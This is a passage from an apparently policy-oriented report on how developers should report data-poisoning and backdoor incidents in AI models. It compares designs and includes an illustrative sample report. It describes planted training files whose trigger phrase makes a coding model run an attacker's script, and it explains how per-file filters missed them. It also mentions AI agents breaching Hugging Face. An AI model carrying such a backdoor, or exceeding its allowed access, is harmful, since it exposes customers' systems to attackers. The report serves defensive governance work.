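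A standard that requires reporting from ingestion onward would produce fewer reports and could still catch a backdoor before anyone used it. One that requires reporting only after an effect would focus on the cases that matter most to users, but a developer could avoid reporting by never testing for effects. Companies have used similar gaps before. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach notification laws, and companies then failed to report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches, according to research that Wei and Heim cite.

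A standard must also grade severity. The OECD lists five levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. The scale ranks anything that has caused harm above anything that hasn't. A misleading memory that a shop planted in 10 people's assistants could therefore rank above an unused backdoor in a coding model with thousands of business customers.

A standard could instead grade three things separately: the stage the campaign reached, the worst plausible result and the number of people exposed. The shop would score "effect, minor, 10 people" and the backdoor "ingestion, severe, thousands". Separate grades are more informative, but a regulator would find it harder to sort a hundred reports quickly. The developer would also have to estimate the worst plausible result, and has a reason to estimate low.

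### Deadlines and the Paris Call

A deadline that runs from the day of discovery is hard to evade, but early reports will contain mistakes. If the deadline runs from the day the developer confirms the attack, the report will be more accurate, but the developer can delay confirmation. As a compromise for severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest that a company file a short notice soon after discovery and add details later. The updates take staff time that a small company may need for the repair.

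Governments and companies can also commit to reporting without setting a deadline. On 9 November 2026, leaders meeting in Paris signed a declaration known as the Paris Call. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers and policymakers to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". It recognises the value of sharing "timely information" on serious cyber incidents, loss of control over AI and other signs that serious harm may follow. It doesn't define "timely" or "serious", and it leaves open whether the signatories need a new mechanism for cooperation.

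The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories to the declaration, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, and reported that the US, China, Google and Meta had not signed. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the declaration as weak. A signatory that found a backdoor could wait six months to warn others and still argue that it had kept its word. But a loose pledge is easier to agree on, and this one could lead to shared definitions that a stricter agreement would need.

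*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October the White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. A developer that finds suspicious documents may not know that day whether they affected its model, so it is reasonable to require a two-line warning immediately, but not a full account.

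### Who reads the report, and who checks it

A standard can make each field public unless the developer justifies withholding it, or confidential unless someone justifies publishing it. A public default makes it harder to hide embarrassing facts, while a confidential default encourages developers to explain their mistakes and reduces the chance that a clerical error reveals a trigger. FLARE-AI's data format can already send public information to databases and full technical details to developers.

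Someone also has to check whether the report is true. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* examines what happened after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. A regulator could investigate such cases itself, though companies may tell it less if it can also fine them. Another option is a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but can't punish anyone. Such a body would need access to training data, which developers guard closely.

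Aviation also has the best-known system for protecting people who report. Pilots and other staff report safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use them to punish the people who sent them. The system has received over 2 million reports since 1975. A similar channel would let an engineer report poisoning that managers wanted to ignore. In the Paris Call, governments promised whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns about "systemic risks", which may not include a small campaign. Full anonymity would protect engineers better, but investigators couldn't ask an anonymous engineer for the planted files.

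### Voluntary or required

AI developers may not join a voluntary reporting system, even though aviation's has succeeded. US railways copied that system, and NASA ran both, but only 23 of 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim think that AI developers may also be reluctant, because they compete fiercely and keep their training data secret. Some already publish reports voluntarily, however. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would regularly report unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. That promise doesn't clearly cover attempts by outsiders to poison or steer the models.

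Some evidence suggests that compulsory reporting reduces harm. Wei and Heim cite a study in which requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. But they also argue that a system meant to punish companies will discourage the frankness needed to learn from incidents. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, propose running mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting together. This could serve both punishment and learning, though someone would have to identify reports of the same event.

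The lessons from aviation and hospitals are also limited because Wei and Heim studied reporting on harm that AI systems cause, not on attacks against those systems. They note separately that sharing details of security weaknesses carries risks, while sharing information about safety hazards is critical to learning. An attacker might read a published report and change tactics, unlike a physical hazard such as ice on a wing.

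### Two possible designs

These choices affect one another. Developers can report rough early suspicions if the system keeps reports confidential, but the threshold for reporting needs to be higher if it publishes every case. The table shows two designs with compatible choices. The dates and thresholds are illustrative.

| Choice | Voluntary and confidential | Mandatory with public notice |
|---|---|---|
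| Trigger | Any suspected attempt | Planted material entered training data, a search index or stored memory |
| Severity | Separate grades for stage, worst plausible result and people exposed | The same grades, with faster action for severe cases |
| Deadline | A target of 7 days, without a penalty | First report in 72 hours, public notice within 45 days |
| Who receives reports | A neutral body, which passes them to members | A regulator, which passes indicators to other developers |
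| What the public sees | A summary twice a year | A notice about each case |
| Who checks | The neutral body compares members' reports | The regulator can inspect records or send in investigators |
| Protection | Nobody can use a report against the company that filed it | Staff who report are safe from retaliation, and prompt reporting reduces fines |

In the earlier illustration, 10 developers together detect 10,000 attempts a year. Of these, 200 enter a system, and 10 of those change answers. Suppose the developers are equally large, and 6 of them join the voluntary design and report everything. Suppose also that the mandatory design covers all 10, but they search less because they must report what they find, so they detect only 80% as many cases.

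| Reports received in a year | Voluntary | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that failed to enter a system | 9,800 × 0.6 = 5,880 | None |
| Ingestions | 200 × 0.6 = 120 | 200 × 0.8 = 160 |
| Of which changed answers | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0.8 = 8 |

The mandatory design receives more of the serious cases here because 80% is more than 60%. If nine developers volunteered, or if the legal duty halved the number of cases developers found, the voluntary design would receive more of them. Nobody has good figures for either percentage.

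The voluntary design would miss everything found by the four developers that stayed out. Their customers would get no warning, and a member's customers might not get one either. The design's public summaries could show that poisoning was increasing without revealing which product to stop using.

The mandatory design would miss the thousands of failed attempts, including trial runs for attacks that later succeed. Companies would also have their lawyers edit every report, so other developers might learn less from each one. And 160 public notices a year is about three a week, enough that many people would stop reading them.

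### A sample report for scenario C

The following illustrative report uses the earlier timeline, in which a developer finds 400 planted files in a coding model's training data on 1 March 2027. Each version contains what the developer knew on the day it sent that version.

| Field | Other developers, 3 March | Regulator, 6 March | Public, 15 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | A coding model | Model M, versions 2.0 and 2.1, which run only on the company's servers | Model M, versions 2.0 and 2.1 |
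| Attempt | Yes | Yes: about 40,000 planted files | Yes: tens of thousands of planted files |
| Ingestion | Yes: 400 files, list attached | Yes: 400 files | Yes: several hundred files |
| Effect | Not yet tested | Early tests suggest a backdoor | The backdoor worked in tests |
| How it works | A phrase triggers a command. Encrypted attachment gives both | A phrase makes the model download and run a script. Inspectors can see the exact wording | A hidden phrase could make the model run an attacker's script |
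| Known harm | None | None | None |
| Signs of use | None in logs since 1 December | None in logs since 1 December. No logs survive from 10 to 30 November, the first three weeks after release | None since 1 December. The company can't rule out use between 10 and 30 November |
| Worst plausible result | An attacker takes over customers' computers | The same, including at two hospitals | An attacker could have taken over customers' computers |
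| People exposed | Not included | About 9,000 business customers | Businesses that used Model M between 10 November and 8 March |
| Who did it | Unknown. Names of the uploading accounts attached | Unknown. Account names and upload times attached | Unknown |
| Why filters missed it | They checked files one at a time and ignored phrases that many files shared | The same. Inspectors can see the filter settings | The filters had a weakness, which the company has fixed |
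| Action taken | Filtered out the phrase and command | Did the same, saved the evidence and asked the code host to remove the files | Filtered out the phrase on 3 March, withdrew the model on 8 March and told customers what to recheck on 15 March |
| What the reader should do | Search for the attached patterns, reply by 8 March and keep this confidential until 15 April | Prepare to warn public bodies that use the model | Search agents' records for downloaded scripts and recheck code from the affected dates |
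| Outside check | None yet | None yet | An independent laboratory reproduced the backdoor |
| Next update | 8 March | 8 March | 30 May |

The regulator doesn't need a copy of the trigger, since its inspectors can look at it on the company's premises and every extra copy could leak. Other developers need a copy, but they don't need the customer figures.

The company would probably most like to omit the three weeks without logs, because "no signs of use" sounds much more reassuring without them and would still be literally true. A standard can prevent this by requiring any such claim to state the period the records cover. Similarly, for effects, the form should offer "not tested" as well as "yes" and "no".

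### Smaller developers and open-weight models

A small developer may be unable to fill in half of this report. It may have no crawl records because it trained on a public dataset that someone else collected, and it may delete user logs quickly to save money or protect privacy. Researchers who tried early versions of FLARE-AI complained that some questions had no "unknown" option, and Longpre and colleagues fixed this. A poisoning standard needs the same option, or small companies will guess or not file at all.

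Too many unknowns would make reports useless, though. A standard could require a few facts that any developer should have, such as the name and version of its training dataset, the files it found and the date it found them. A larger developer or the dataset's maintainer could investigate the rest. Longpre and colleagues also warn that machine-readable reports may favour large organisations, which can afford to connect their systems to them. A plain web form that produces the same file would reduce this advantage.

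Lawmakers could spare small companies the paperwork by exempting them, but a company with five employees can publish a model that a million people download. A threshold based on downloads or users would reflect the danger better than one based on revenue. Download counts are also imperfect, since one copy may serve a whole company and another may never be used.

Developers that publish a model's weights for anyone to download face a harder problem because they can't recall the copies, usually don't know who has them and can't see whether anyone has used a trigger. Others may have built new models from the poisoned one under different names. In the sample report, the entries for people exposed and signs of use would both be "unknown". The report would need other entries instead, such as digital fingerprints that identify the poisoned files, the known models built from them and a safe version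 to switch to.

Such a developer also can't filter out the trigger phrase for its users, or safely publish the phrase so that users can block it themselves. It could instead release a filter containing only a hash of the phrase, which can recognise the phrase without revealing it. But this works only against the exact wording, and an attacker could recover a short or common phrase by testing millions of guesses.

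Because the developer sees so little, a standard for open-weight models would depend more on reports from other people. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that models anyone can run locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No developer would have logs of such an attack, but the victims might. The site that hosts the model could also warn users on its download page, even if the developer had gone out of business.

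The Paris Call's passage on open-weight models acknowledges the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, but doesn't mention models that were already poisoned when their developers published them. Hugging Face and Mistral, which both have a large stake in open models, signed the Call and so have at least agreed to discuss how to report incidents.
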